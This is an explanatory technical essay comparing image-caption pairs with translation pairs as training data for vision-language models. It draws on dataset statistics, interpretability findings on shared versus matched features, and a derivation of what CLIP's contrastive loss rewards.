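# Image captions and translations as training data for shared representations

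## Paired data, shared features and the argument from languages to images

Paired data are training examples that each combine a sentence with its translation, or an image with a text about it. Models use them to learn which inputs belong together. Translation systems have long learned from translated sentences. Models that search, describe or generate images learn from images with captions, which people wrote for training or published beside the image on a web page.

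Translations and captioned images both pair two inputs that have little in common on the surface. A model that has read enough German and English may use one internal representation for *Hund* and *dog*. It could come to use the same representation for a photograph of a dog, or it could use a separate one that is reliably linked to the word. An internal direction for "dog" that a researcher finds using text would work unchanged on images in the first case but not in the second.

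### A translation pair and a caption pair

The *Multi30K* dataset (Elliott, Frank and colleagues, 2016) has both captions and translations for the same 31,014 photographs. Professionals translated one English description of each photograph into German. Crowdworkers who could see the photographs wrote five German descriptions of each from scratch.

One photograph shows men at work on a wall. "Brick layers constructing a wall" and "Maurer bauen eine Wand" form a translation pair because both refer to the same workers, action and wall. A large collection of such pairs is called a translation corpus, bitext or parallel data. The photograph and any one text about it form a caption pair. Captions of the same photograph can include different details. One English writer mentioned scaffolding and the red colour of the brick, while a German writer mentioned neither and wrote of two bricklayers building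 a house. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader couldn't work out from either what the men are wearing or where they stand in the frame.

Because the translators never saw the photographs, one of them described a girl "gliding" down the street on skates with a German verb that means floating. A translator tries to carry over whatever the source sentence contains, while a caption writer picks a few facts out of a scene. Translators have some freedom too. Sulubacak, Caglayan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multimodal Machine Translation through Visuals and Speech* that even a single sentence usually has numerous acceptable translations. But those mostly differ in wording, while two captions of one image can differ in which facts they mention.

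Captioned images differ from translations in a second way. Images and text are different modalities, or kinds of input, whereas German and English are both text. If images and text turn out to share less than two languages do, the reason could be either this difference in modality or the content that captions leave out.

### Encoders, embeddings and features

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers of fixed length, called an embedding. An embedding is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of the same length in a common space, so a program can measure how closely an image vector and a text vector point the same way. CLIP's training objective, the contrastive loss, raises that similarity for true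 pairs relative to mismatched ones. A language model instead uses a single network that processes the whole input and computes internal vectors at every layer, which researchers study in much the same way.

One embedding mixes many properties. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each recognisable property has its own direction, called a feature, and that an embedding is a sum of a few features, each scaled by how strongly the property is present. The embedding of a dog on a beach would then be a sum of the scaled directions for dog, sand and daylight.

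Nobody labels the directions in advance, so researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on many embeddings from the model under study. It scores an embedding against several thousand candidate directions, sets nearly all the scores to zero, and approximates the embedding by adding up the few directions that remain. Training adjusts the candidates until the rebuilt embeddings are close to the originals. Because the network can use only a few directions for each embedding, the candidates tend to match properties that recur. Researchers then name each direction after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

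Sparse autoencoders are useful, but the directions they find depend partly on their random starting points. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five of them on the same embeddings, each with 4,096 directions and a different starting point. The average similarity between runs was only 0.16 across all directions, but 0.92 among the 512 most heavily used, which account for about 99% of all activation. Findings about common features, such as "red" and "two women", are therefore more reliable than findings about rare ones, such as "yaks".

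### Three outcomes for one concept

The features for "dog" in a model trained on many captioned photographs of dogs could take more than one form.

It could have a *shared feature*, a single direction that becomes active for both a photograph of a poodle and the sentence "a dog is asleep on the stairs". Adding that direction to an embedding would move it towards the concept of a dog, whether it came from a picture or a text.

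The model could instead have *matched features*, where one direction becomes active on photographs of dogs, a different direction becomes active on sentences about dogs, and the two rise together on true pairs. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found cases like this in CLIP. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on image and text embeddings, then measured how closely each image feature correlated with each text feature across many pairs. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means perpendicular. That distance corresponds to an angle of roughly 55 degrees. For "policeman" the distance was 0.50, or 60 degrees.

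A *modality-specific feature* carries information that only one modality has. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give the example of cropping artefacts in an image in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. For the dog, an image-specific feature might carry the exact angle of the left ear, which captions almost never mention. A text-specific feature might carry whether the writer capitalised "dog".

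Dhimoïla and colleagues distinguish the inputs that activate a feature from the information it carries, so a feature that responds only to images isn't necessarily modality-specific. For example, a direction may respond only to photographs of dogs, but captions also contain the information "dog", so the direction may have a matching one for text. This distinction affects how to read a common result. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features in four image-text models respond almost exclusively to one modality, a pattern that *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) calls a "split dictionary". A split dictionary alone is weak evidence against shared information, and Papadimitriou and colleagues also found many links between image features and text features that become active on the same pairs and point in similar directions.

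The autoencoder can even produce some of the split. It keeps only the highest-scoring directions for each input, so a direction that scores slightly higher on images than on texts may be kept for images but almost never for texts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that a different autoencoder design finds more features that respond to both modalities. Its example is a photograph of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah", which may at first activate separate features and then converge on one for "zebra". Whether a model appears to share one feature or match two therefore depends partly on the autoencoder used to study it.

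### Why good retrieval does not decide between them

The standard test of an image-text model is retrieval. The model receives an image and ranks a few thousand captions, and the score is how often the right caption comes first. A high score doesn't prove that the model has shared features, because matched features can also produce one.

The reason is that retrieval only requires the right caption to be closer to the image than the wrong ones, even if it is not close. Suppose the image direction for "dog" lies 55 degrees from the text direction for "dog" and 85 degrees from the text direction for "cat". Retrieval will still rank the dog caption above the cat caption for a photograph of a dog, although images and text share no direction for "dog".

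Lee and colleagues used the two separately trained autoencoders to describe each image and each caption by its list of active features, then tried to retrieve captions by comparing the lists. The right caption came first 0.0% of the time, as expected, since feature 12 in one list has nothing to do with feature 12 in the other. They then renumbered the text features, without changing their directions, so that each had the same number as the image feature it correlated with best. The score rose to 16.0%, compared with 6.1% for a single autoencoder trained on both modalities. These scores come from the feature lists, so they don't measure how well CLIP itself retrieves captions. But they show that a table of correspondences between two separate sets of features is enough to make some retrieval possible.

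### Captioning as translation

Researchers were treating captions as translations before any of these models existed. In *Object Recognition as Machine Translation*, Duygulu, Barnard and colleagues (2002) cut 4,500 stock photographs into regions, sorted the regions into 500 types by colour, texture and shape, and treated the types as the words of a foreign language. Each photograph came with four or five English keywords. Nobody had recorded which keyword belonged to which region, just as a translation corpus does not record which French word goes with which English one, so they borrowed a method from statistical translation. It starts with a rough table of how likely each word is for each type of region, uses the table to guess the correspondences in every photograph, counts the guesses to get a better table, and repeats.

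They wrote that collections of annotated images "are aligned bitexts", but had noted a page earlier that the keywords describe specific content in the images, "but not all of it". The method learned to label ocean regions "ocean", though only 80 of the 371 keywords were ever the likeliest word for any type of region. It learned a lexicon, a table linking two separate vocabularies, rather than what would now be called a shared representation.

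Neural translation systems of the time used an encoder to compress the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and a decoder to write the translation from it word by word. To caption images, *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with an image-recognition network that had first been trained to classify pictures. Training then raised the probability of the human caption given the image. The paper described captioning as "translating" an image into its description. On one test set the system scored 59 on a measure of word overlap with human captions, where the previous best system had scored 25 and people scored about 69. Training required the image vector to be useful for predicting the next word of a caption, but did not require it to resemble the vector that a text encoder would compute for the same caption.

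By 2022 the analogy had spread from captioning to general-purpose models. In *Image as a Foreign Language*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) presented BEiT-3, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of texts, images and image-text pairs. They called the language of images "Imglish" and the pairs "parallel sentences". However, BEiT-3 still processes images and text partly separately. Each layer has an attention component that both modalities share, plus one sub-network for images and another for text. Across all layers, the shared attention component has 317 million parameters, while the image and text sub-networks have 692 million each. Wang and colleagues kept these sub-networks separate so that the model would capture more modality-specific information.

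*Vision as a Dialect* (2025) goes further in the same direction by adding visual tokens to a language model's vocabulary, so that one network predicts words and pieces of pictures with one loss. Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models Using MoE Routers*, still describe contrastive training on images and text as "highly analogous to the cross-lingual setting". Each time, researchers successfully carried over a training method, but the claim that the resulting features are shared needs a separate argument.

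### The argument from languages to images

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, come closest to stating that argument in full. They start from the fact that one set of parameters can process several languages, computer code, images and sound. A model could do this with a separate region of its internal space for each. They propose that it uses a common one, because inputs that differ on the surface often share concepts, most obviously a sentence and its translation, but also an image and its caption. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is:

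1. The two members of a pair have the same meaning.
2. Representing that meaning once costs a model less than representing it twice.
3. Languages do come to share features.
4. So images and text should come to share features too.

The first premise is harder to defend for caption pairs, because an image and its caption are not exact semantic equivalents, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They find that a model's internal vectors for an image and its caption are more similar than those for an image and a random caption. This is again a comparison, and matched features would give the same result. Their experiments that alter the internal vectors and observe the output are a harder test. The premise may still hold for some concepts and fail for others, since captions often mention a dog but hardly ever the angle of its ear.

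The second premise is about economy, and it depends on how the model is built. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) hypothesises that limited capacity forces a multilingual model to develop shared representations instead of separate ones for each language. That makes sense when a single network processes every language. CLIP has two networks, and each needs its own parameters to recognise dogs however their outputs are arranged in the common space, so sharing saves much less. Limited capacity may also merge the wrong directions. Lee and colleagues prove that a sparse autoencoder with room for every direction does best to keep the image and text versions of a concept separate if they differ at all. With less room, it has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those that lie close together, which may belong to different concepts. The proof concerns the autoencoder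 and not the image-text model, but it is a reason not to assume that limited capacity always favours shared meaning.

Translation pairs satisfy the first premise almost completely, but they raise a problem for the step from the third premise to the conclusion. That step assumes that languages share features because of paired meaning, so another kind of pair should have the same effect. But Bandarkar and colleagues note that current language models form language-independent representations in their middle layers even though their training typically includes no objective that aligns translations. If two languages can come to share features with little help from pairs, the cause may be something else they have in common, such as being processed by the same network as the same kind of symbols. Images that enter through their own encoder do not share this with text.

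## What a translation keeps and what a caption leaves out

The argument from languages to images assumes that the two members of a pair have the same meaning. We can check how well translations and captions satisfy that assumption by examining the data, without training a model. Multi30K is a good place to start because it has both German translations and independent German descriptions for the same photographs.

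### The same photographs, translated and described

The English sentence about the girl "gliding" on skates also says that she is trendy, talking on her cellphone and moving slowly down a street. The German translation keeps all of this except the verb. Two independent descriptions of the photograph, one in each language, have less in common. The English one mentions a young girl on her cellphone while skating, and the German one mentions a woman in a blue shirt on the phone while roller-skating.

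The texts differ in length in a similar way. The English sentences that Elliott and colleagues sent for translation averaged 11.9 words, and their German translations 11.1. The independent descriptions averaged 12.3 words in English but only 9.6 in German. German compound words lower the count in both German sets, so they don't explain why the translations are longer than the descriptions. More likely, a translator has to account for everything in a long sentence, while someone describing a photograph can stop once the description seems good enough. Pay may also have mattered, since the translations cost €0.06 per word, while the writers of the descriptions were paid $0.05 for each one, regardless of length.

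### Predicting the German text from a sentence or from an image

If a translation keeps more than a caption does, an English sentence should be a better guide to its German counterpart than a photograph is. *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Elliott, Barrault and colleagues, 2017) reports a competition that allows a rough comparison. In one task, systems received a photograph with an English description and translated the description into German. In the other, they received only a photograph and described it in German.

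The organisers scored each output by its overlap with human-written German texts. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the human text. Meteor also gives partial credit for synonyms and for words with the same stem. Sulubacak and colleagues point out that such metrics penalise a correct text that is worded differently.

Caglayan, Aransa and colleagues (2016), in *Does Multimodality Help Human and Machine for Translation and Image Captioning?*, had already run a similar comparison with people. Sixteen native German speakers wrote German sentences for 80 photographs. In one condition they saw only the photograph, and in another they translated a single English description without seeing the photograph.

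| Study | Input | Human texts used for scoring | Meteor | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott and colleagues | Best system, English sentence and image | Translation of that sentence | 54.0 | 33.4 |
| Elliott and colleagues | Same team's system, English sentence only | Translation of that sentence | 53.8 | 33.2 |
| Elliott and colleagues | Best system, image only | Independent descriptions | 23.4 | 9.1 |
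| Caglayan and colleagues | People, English sentence only | Independent descriptions | 33.0 | 8.4 |
| Caglayan and colleagues | People, image only | Independent descriptions | 38.1 | 15.0 |

The systems scored more than twice as high when given a sentence as when given an image, but the human reference texts used for scoring account for some of that gap. A translation system's input already contains the facts in the reference, which is a translation of that input, while a captioning system has to predict which facts the reference's writer chose to mention. The two tasks also used different photographs.

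One entry in the translation task allows a fairer comparison. It generated several German captions from the photograph and used the English sentence only to choose among them. It had a Meteor score of 20.2 on the same photographs and translations as the other entries. Human judges rated how well each output preserved the meaning of the English, from 0 to 100. This entry averaged 36.6 and the best system 77.8. A weak captioning component could explain some of the low score, so the result shows only that these candidate captions rarely matched what the English writer had chosen to say.

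The order is reversed in the human experiment, where people who saw only the photograph scored higher than those who translated a sentence. This is presumably because a faithful translation repeats one English writer's choice of facts, while the German describers chose their own. The test was small, and the researchers suspected biases in the dataset. Still, it suggests that an image is more useful than a sentence for predicting what other people will write about the image, although the sentence is more useful for predicting its own translation.

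Adding the image to the sentence made almost no difference to the best team's word-overlap scores, but the human judges rated its system with images at 77.8 and its text-only system at 65.1. Images did not always help, since another team's stronger text-only system did better than its counterpart with images. When an image does help, it can resolve an ambiguity in the English. For example, French needs different verbs for a motorcycle "passing" another vehicle and a train "passing" over water.

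### What caption writers choose to mention

Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, counted what captions contain. They used the Crossmodal dataset, which has 3,600 photographs from around the world with captions in 36 languages, and studied seven of those languages. They translated every caption into English with GPT-4 so that the same software could analyse them all. A parser then turned each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations. "A black dog under a table" would give two objects, one attribute and one relation. They combined the lists from several captions of the same photograph, counting each item once.

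Three captions in one language mentioned an average of 2.98 different objects between them, while three captions in three different languages mentioned 4.35, or 46.0% more. Relations rose by 66.1%, from 1.77 to 2.94, and attributes by 66.8%, from 1.78 to 2.97. Both sets had the same number of captions, so the increase isn't simply the result of reading more text. Many of the objects that the single-language captions left out were in the background or were parts of larger objects, such as a single key on a keyboard. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to language and culture, though the habits of individual writers may also contribute.

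Caption writers' omissions follow patterns. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) links the captions in the same dataset to the things visible in each photograph. Writers in every language were very likely to mention people and animals and unlikely to mention clothing accessories, but how often they mentioned landscape varied by language. They also preferred mid-level categories, which would mean writing "dog" more often than "poodle" or "animal". A caption may therefore name an object but leave out much of what the photograph shows about it.

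The image also influences how people write captions. Berger, Frermann and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions*, collected about 3 million captions of 600,000 images in English, German, Chinese and Japanese. They trained classifiers to predict, from the image alone, whether its captions would use features such as a numeral, a negation or the passive voice. The images contained information that helped predict these features. For example, captions of a photograph of a man throwing a child into the air describe the man's action. When the thrower is outside the frame, captions more often say that the child "is thrown".

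Some of these habits remove information predictably. Berger and colleagues confirmed on their large collection that people tend to give exact numbers for up to about four objects and to use words such as "many" for more, so the caption of a photograph of nine sheep probably won't include the number. Captions also rarely mention what is absent. Negation occurred at a rate of about 0.5% in English and 0.02% in Chinese. Numerals were much more common in Chinese (34%) than in English (13%), but comparisons between the languages are rough because most of the Chinese captions came from a separate image collection.

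### Four departures from one-to-one

Chun (2025) argues in *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning* that even careful labeling can't give each image exactly one correct text and each text exactly one correct image. Chun uses "multiplicity" to mean that one item has several plausible partners. Caption pairs depart from one-to-one matching in four ways: the text omits things the image shows, many texts fit one image, many images fit one text, and the text adds things the image doesn't show. These often occur together but have different causes.

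Omission concerns a single pair, such as an image and its caption. If everyone captioned every photograph of a dog "a dog", the captions would be identical, but they would still leave out the dog's breed, its position and the background.

Many texts can fit one image because writers choose different facts and different words. COCO is a widely used collection of photographs that each came with five captions. Chun reports that after people checked which other captions in the collection also fitted, the average photograph had 17.9 fitting captions, most of them written for other photographs.

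In the same check, the average caption fitted 8.5 photographs, although the dataset listed only one. This is largely because each detail a writer leaves out allows the caption to fit more images. Chun gives the extreme case of the caption "photo", which fits every photograph in a dataset. The averages for COCO probably don't apply to other collections, because its images all show objects of 80 common kinds and so resemble one another more than images from the web do.

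Text can also contain information that is not in the image. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes text meant to replace an image from text meant to accompany it. Alt text, which screen readers read aloud to people who can't see the image, is meant to replace it. The caption printed under an image in an encyclopedia or newspaper is meant to accompany it, and its writer assumes that the reader can see the image. In an example from the Wikipedia article on bananas, the alt text describes the visible scene, while the caption has almost no visual detail and explains why the image is relevant to the article.

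Kreiss and colleagues collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that have both alt text and a caption. Common word pairs in the alt texts include "white shirt" and "baseball cap", while the captions more often contain names and dates, such as "San Francisco" and "19th century". The two texts for an image were more similar to each other than randomly matched texts were, so they share some content. Earlier work they cite found that proper nouns make up 20% of captions in *The New York Times* and are absent from COCO. An image and its caption can each contain information that the other lacks. For example, a photograph of a cyclist may show the colour of his jersey but not which race he is riding in, while the caption may say only "Tour de France".

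The source of the text therefore matters when researchers collect image-text pairs from the web. Kreiss and colleagues estimate that about 91% of images on English Wikipedia have a printed caption and only 6% have alt text, some of which is just the word "Image". A collection of printed captions will contain many names and background facts, while one of alt text will be closer to the descriptions in Multi30K.

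### Translation pairs under the same scrutiny

Translations are not one-to-one either. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found that one sentence, about the President cutting off a speaker, appears almost 800 times in a parliamentary corpus, with 36 different French translations. They also asked ten translators to translate the same 500 sentences. Scored against one another, the translators averaged 44.8 BLEU for French and 34.0 for German. The best system in the 2017 competition scored 33.4. Competent German translators agree on wording only about that much, so the system's score doesn't indicate that two thirds of the meaning was lost. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the texts were different.

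Correct translations of a sentence differ mostly in wording, such as the choice between an active and a passive sentence, so one can usually replace another without changing what a reader learns. Correct captions of a photograph are less interchangeable because one may include details that another leaves out. For example, "a man on a horse" may fit two photographs, while "a man in a red coat on a horse" fits only one of them.

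Translators sometimes have to add or drop information. Ghazvininejad and Knight (2016) point out in *Humans Outperform Machines at the Bilingual Shannon Game* that Persian has separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, so a translator who meets the English word "uncle" has to decide which one is meant. Ott and colleagues mention that the target language may also require a gender, tense or number that the source sentence doesn't supply. These gaps are similar to omissions in captions, but each involves one detail in a sentence whose other details have counterparts in the other language.

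The sentences in a pair differ much more when nobody wrote one as a translation of the other. To build large corpora cheaply, researchers use software to search web pages in two languages for sentences that seem to match. According to *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2024), the matches may be human translations, machine translations, or texts that people wrote separately on the same topic.

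For *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank*, Briakou and Carpuat (2020) had bilingual annotators check 1,039 English-French sentence pairs from WikiMatrix, a corpus that software had extracted from Wikipedia. The annotators judged only 369 pairs (36%) to be equivalent in meaning, 418 to differ somewhat, and 252 to be unrelated, even though Briakou and Carpuat had already removed obviously bad pairs. The annotators agreed only moderately about where a small difference begins, so the boundary between the first two groups is uncertain.

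In one pair, the English sentence says that Alexander Muir's song "The Maple Leaf Forever" served for many years as an unofficial Canadian anthem. The French sentence says that Muir composed the song and that it is an English Canadian patriotic song. The writers picked different facts about the song, much as two people do when they caption the same photograph. Texts in two languages can be as selective as captions when neither is a translation of the other.

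Audits of other corpora give a wide range of results:

- *UPRPRC* (2025), which describes a corpus of United Nations documents, had three language models check whether matched passages belonged together. At the setting used for the final corpus, they accepted between 94% and 99%.
- In an earlier audit of corpora from the web, Kreutzer and colleagues found mismatched meanings in 15% of pairs from ParaCrawl and 32% from CCMatrix.
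- For English and Lombard, a language of northern Italy, the same audit found that only 12% of WikiMatrix pairs were usable translations, according to *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026).

Many of the bad pairs are not translations at all. *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (2025) has separate categories for completely wrong translations, text copied without translation, text in the wrong language and strings that are not language. Even in the standard training data that Ott and colleagues studied, 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs had a copy of the source sentence in place of a translation. Filtering software can remove many such errors, but subtler differences are harder to catch. Briakou and Carpuat found that the similarity model behind WikiMatrix missed many of them.

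Filtering can remove wrong captions, but even a correct caption leaves out most of the photograph. Captions repeatedly omit the same kinds of detail, such as exact counts, accessories and backgrounds, whereas mismatched sentences in a translation corpus are wrong in a different way each time.

### How large the difference is

Information theory offers one way to put a size on the difference. If a model predicts a text word by word, the cost of the text in bits measures how surprising the model finds it. A perfectly predicted text costs nothing. The partner in a pair is informative to the extent that seeing it lowers the cost:

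information from the partner = cost of the text alone − cost of the text given its partner

*It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) measured this for translation models trained on debates of the European Parliament. Encoding an average German sentence took 167.6 bits when the model had only the preceding German words, and 63.6 bits when it also had the English sentence. The English reduced the total by 104 bits, or 62%. The average reduction over 20 languages was 64%.

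Experiments with people gave a similar result. Ghazvininejad and Knight asked players to guess an English translation one character at a time, some with the Spanish original in view and some without. They estimate that seeing the Spanish reduced the information needed to specify each character from 1.25 bits to about 0.42, or by 66%. The sample was only a few thousand guesses, and the true figure with the Spanish could be between 0.21 and 0.48. Players who worked in teams and could see the Spanish guessed the next character correctly on their first attempt 94.3% of the time.

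The 62% figure is a low estimate of how much of a translation's content its source determines. A model can't predict which wording the translator will choose, so each of the 36 French versions of one sentence about the President would take extra bits to encode, even if they all state the same facts. The remaining bits also reflect whatever the model failed to learn. These results therefore do not mean that translations lose a third of the meaning.

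No equally good measurement exists for captions. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that giving a model an image reduced the information needed to encode the accompanying text by about 8 nats, or 11.5 bits, roughly the amount in two or three words. But the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and many of the texts had little to do with them. A full-size photograph would give today's models far more information about a careful description, so the gap between 11.5 and 104 bits greatly exaggerates the difference between captions and translations.

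However good the model is, a text can't carry more information about an image than the text contains. An average English sentence in the parliamentary corpus took 154 bits to encode, and a caption of a dozen words will usually take about that many or fewer. A photograph takes up millions of bits on disk. Most of those bits record fine texture that nobody would count as meaning, but even the positions, colours and shapes of the objects in a busy street are more than one such sentence can specify.

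The most direct comparison comes from Ye and colleagues, who checked their own method by asking 15 native speakers whether GPT-4's English translations of the captions were faithful. The speakers judged that the translations kept 98.4% of the important information about objects, colours and spatial relations. Captions that people wrote independently in two languages for the same photographs shared only 63.1% of their objects and 39.5% of their relations. People judged the first figure and software computed the other two, so parsing errors may have widened the gap. Captions also leave out anything in the photographs that no writer mentioned, which these percentages don't count.

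## What the training loss extracts from a pair

Training on pairs adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the pairs. The model receives no list of what each image or sentence contains, so a property that captions leave out can influence it only if representing that property lowers the loss. The formula for the loss is enough to work out when that happens.

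### The contrastive loss

Training goes through the data in batches of $N$ pairs. Call the images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the texts $y_1, \dots, y_N$, so that $y_i$ is the text that belongs to $x_i$. The image encoder $f$ and the text encoder $g$ each return a vector of length one, and the score of an image and a text is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\tau}$$

The dot product on top is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the model learns along with its other parameters. A small temperature stretches the range of possible scores. CLIP's loss, as Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, present it, is

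$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s(x_i,y_k)}}+\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s(x_k,y_i)}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all $N$ texts. Raising $e$ to the power of each score makes the values positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1. The second fraction is the probability of the right image for a given text, out of all $N$ images. The negative logarithm turns each probability into a penalty that is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

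Each batch is a set of $2N$ multiple-choice questions, and the loss is the average penalty. A model that gives every option equal probability has a penalty of $\log N$ per question, or 13 bits in a batch of 8,192 pairs. The formula isn't specific to images, so it works just as well when $x$ is an English sentence and $y$ is its German translation.

### The score that minimises the loss

Suppose someone who knows all the statistics of the dataset has to answer one of these questions. They see an image $x$ and $N$ texts. One text came from the texts that accompany $x$, and the others came at random from the whole dataset.

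If text $k$ is the right one, the probability of seeing this set of texts is $p(y_k \mid x)$ times the product of $p(y_j)$ for all the other texts. Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a text given the image, and $p(y)$ is its probability in the whole dataset. If we divide by the product of $p(y_j)$ over all $N$ texts, which doesn't depend on $k$, we get $p(y_k \mid x)/p(y_k)$. In the best answer, each text's probability is therefore proportional to this ratio.

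A logarithmic penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{s(x,y_k)}$, so the ideal score must satisfy

$$s(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + a(x)$$

The extra term $a(x)$ appears because adding the same amount to the scores of all the texts for one image changes none of the probabilities. The other half of the loss gives the same result with the roles exchanged, $\log p(x \mid y)/p(x) + b(y)$. Both ratios equal $p(x,y)/(p(x)\,p(y))$, where $p(x,y)$ is the probability of drawing the image and the text together. Hence $a(x)$ must equal $b(y)$ for every image and every text, and as long as any image could occur with any text, however rarely, that is only possible if both are the same constant:

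$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) likewise finds that the two-way loss fixes the ideal score up to one additive constant. The average of the logarithm over true pairs is the mutual information of images and texts, the amount of information that a pair shares. Uesaka and colleagues restate a proof that no score can reduce the loss below the guessing level by more than this average. With large batches, the lowest possible loss is therefore about $\log N$ minus the mutual information.

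Real models only approximate the ideal score. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) proves that two separate encoders can approximate any joint distribution of two modalities as closely as desired, so the two-encoder design is not an obstacle in principle. However, the number of embedding dimensions can limit how well a model represents the ideal score. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) summarises a proof that embeddings with $d$ dimensions can't represent this score exactly if the table of scores has rank above $d+1$, where the rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others.

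*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) makes the more basic objection that good representations don't need to capture pointwise mutual information at all. Closer estimates of mutual information do not seem to produce better representations, and some methods that use no mismatched pairs have outperformed this loss. The ideal score may therefore be a poor guide to which representations are useful. For captions, however, the question is which properties the loss rewards, and the ideal score is still the right guide to that.

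### Seven bits and four bits

In a hypothetical dataset, every image shows one of 8 objects in one of 4 colours against one of 4 backgrounds. The three properties are independent, and the options for each are equally likely. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so the object carries 3 bits, the colour 2 and the background 2. There are 128 different images, each with 7 bits of content.

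In the translation pairs, each English sentence describes an image completely ("a brown dog on a beach") and has exactly one German translation. The right German sentence has probability 1 given the English and 1/128 in the dataset as a whole. The ratio is 128, so the ideal score for every pair is log₂ 128 = 7 bits, which is also the amount of information the two sentences share.

Suppose that caption writers always name the object, toss a coin to decide whether to name the colour, and never name the background. An image of a brown dog on a beach gets the caption "a dog" half the time and "a brown dog" the other half. Over the whole dataset, the caption "a dog" has probability 1/16, because the image must show a dog (1/8) and the writer must leave out the colour (1/2). "A brown dog" has probability 1/64, because the image must show a brown dog (1/32) and the writer must name the colour (1/2).

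| Text | Probability given its partner | Probability overall | Ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 1/2 | 1/16 | 8 | 3 bits |
| "a brown dog" | 1/2 | 1/64 | 32 | 5 bits |
| German translation of "a brown dog on a beach" | 1 | 1/128 | 128 | 7 bits |

The two kinds of caption are equally common, so the average is 4 bits. Counting uncertainty gives the same figure. Without the image, a caption has 5 bits of uncertainty: 3 for the object, 1 for whether the writer names a colour, and an average of 1 for which colour it is. The image removes all but the 1 bit for whether the writer names a colour, a reduction of 4 bits.

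An image with 7 bits of content thus shares only 4 with its caption. The caption leaves out 2 bits about the background and 1 about the colour. Researchers call it an information imbalance when one member of a pair carries more information than the other.

In a batch of 8,192 pairs, even a perfect model would average a penalty of about 9 bits with the captions (13 − 4) and about 6 with the translations (13 − 7). The caption batch contains roughly 128 copies of "a brown dog" and 512 of "a dog", and nobody could tell which was written for this brown dog.

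"A brown dog" scores 2 bits higher than "a dog" because it rules out more images. This holds even if writers seldom mention colour. If a fraction $q$ of captions name the colour, the shared information is $3 + 2q$ bits, but the ideal score of "a brown dog" is still 5 bits. The ideal solution therefore retains a rarely mentioned property, but a model may learn it slowly or not at all because it contributes little to the average loss.

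The coin toss is a simplification. Real writers are more likely to mention a dog's colour when the dog is blue than when it is brown, so the bare caption "a dog" is weak evidence of an ordinary colour, and the pair shares slightly more information than the formula gives.

We can also translate the captions. A caption and its German translation share all 5 bits: the 4 that the caption shares with the image, and 1 for whether the writer mentioned colour. The translation keeps the writer's choice about colour, which can't be recovered from the image.

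### What earns nothing

Every caption is exactly as likely for an image of a brown dog on a beach as for an image of a brown dog in a kitchen, so the two images have the same ideal score with each caption.

We can divide the content of an image into a property $v$ and everything else, $u$. If $v$ never changes the probability of any caption once $u$ is known, then $p(y \mid u, v) = p(y \mid u)$. The ideal score is then $\log p(y \mid u)/p(y)$ plus a constant, so it doesn't depend on $v$. An encoder can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without representing $v$. Collecting more captions from writers with the same habits doesn't change this, because the probabilities stay the same.

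However, an encoder can still represent a property that does not reduce the loss. The loss depends only on dot products between image vectors and text vectors, so it stays the same if the image encoder stores the background in a direction perpendicular to every text vector. Such a direction would be a modality-specific feature. Creating one does not reduce the loss, but an encoder may have one for other reasons, such as its starting parameters or earlier training on images alone.

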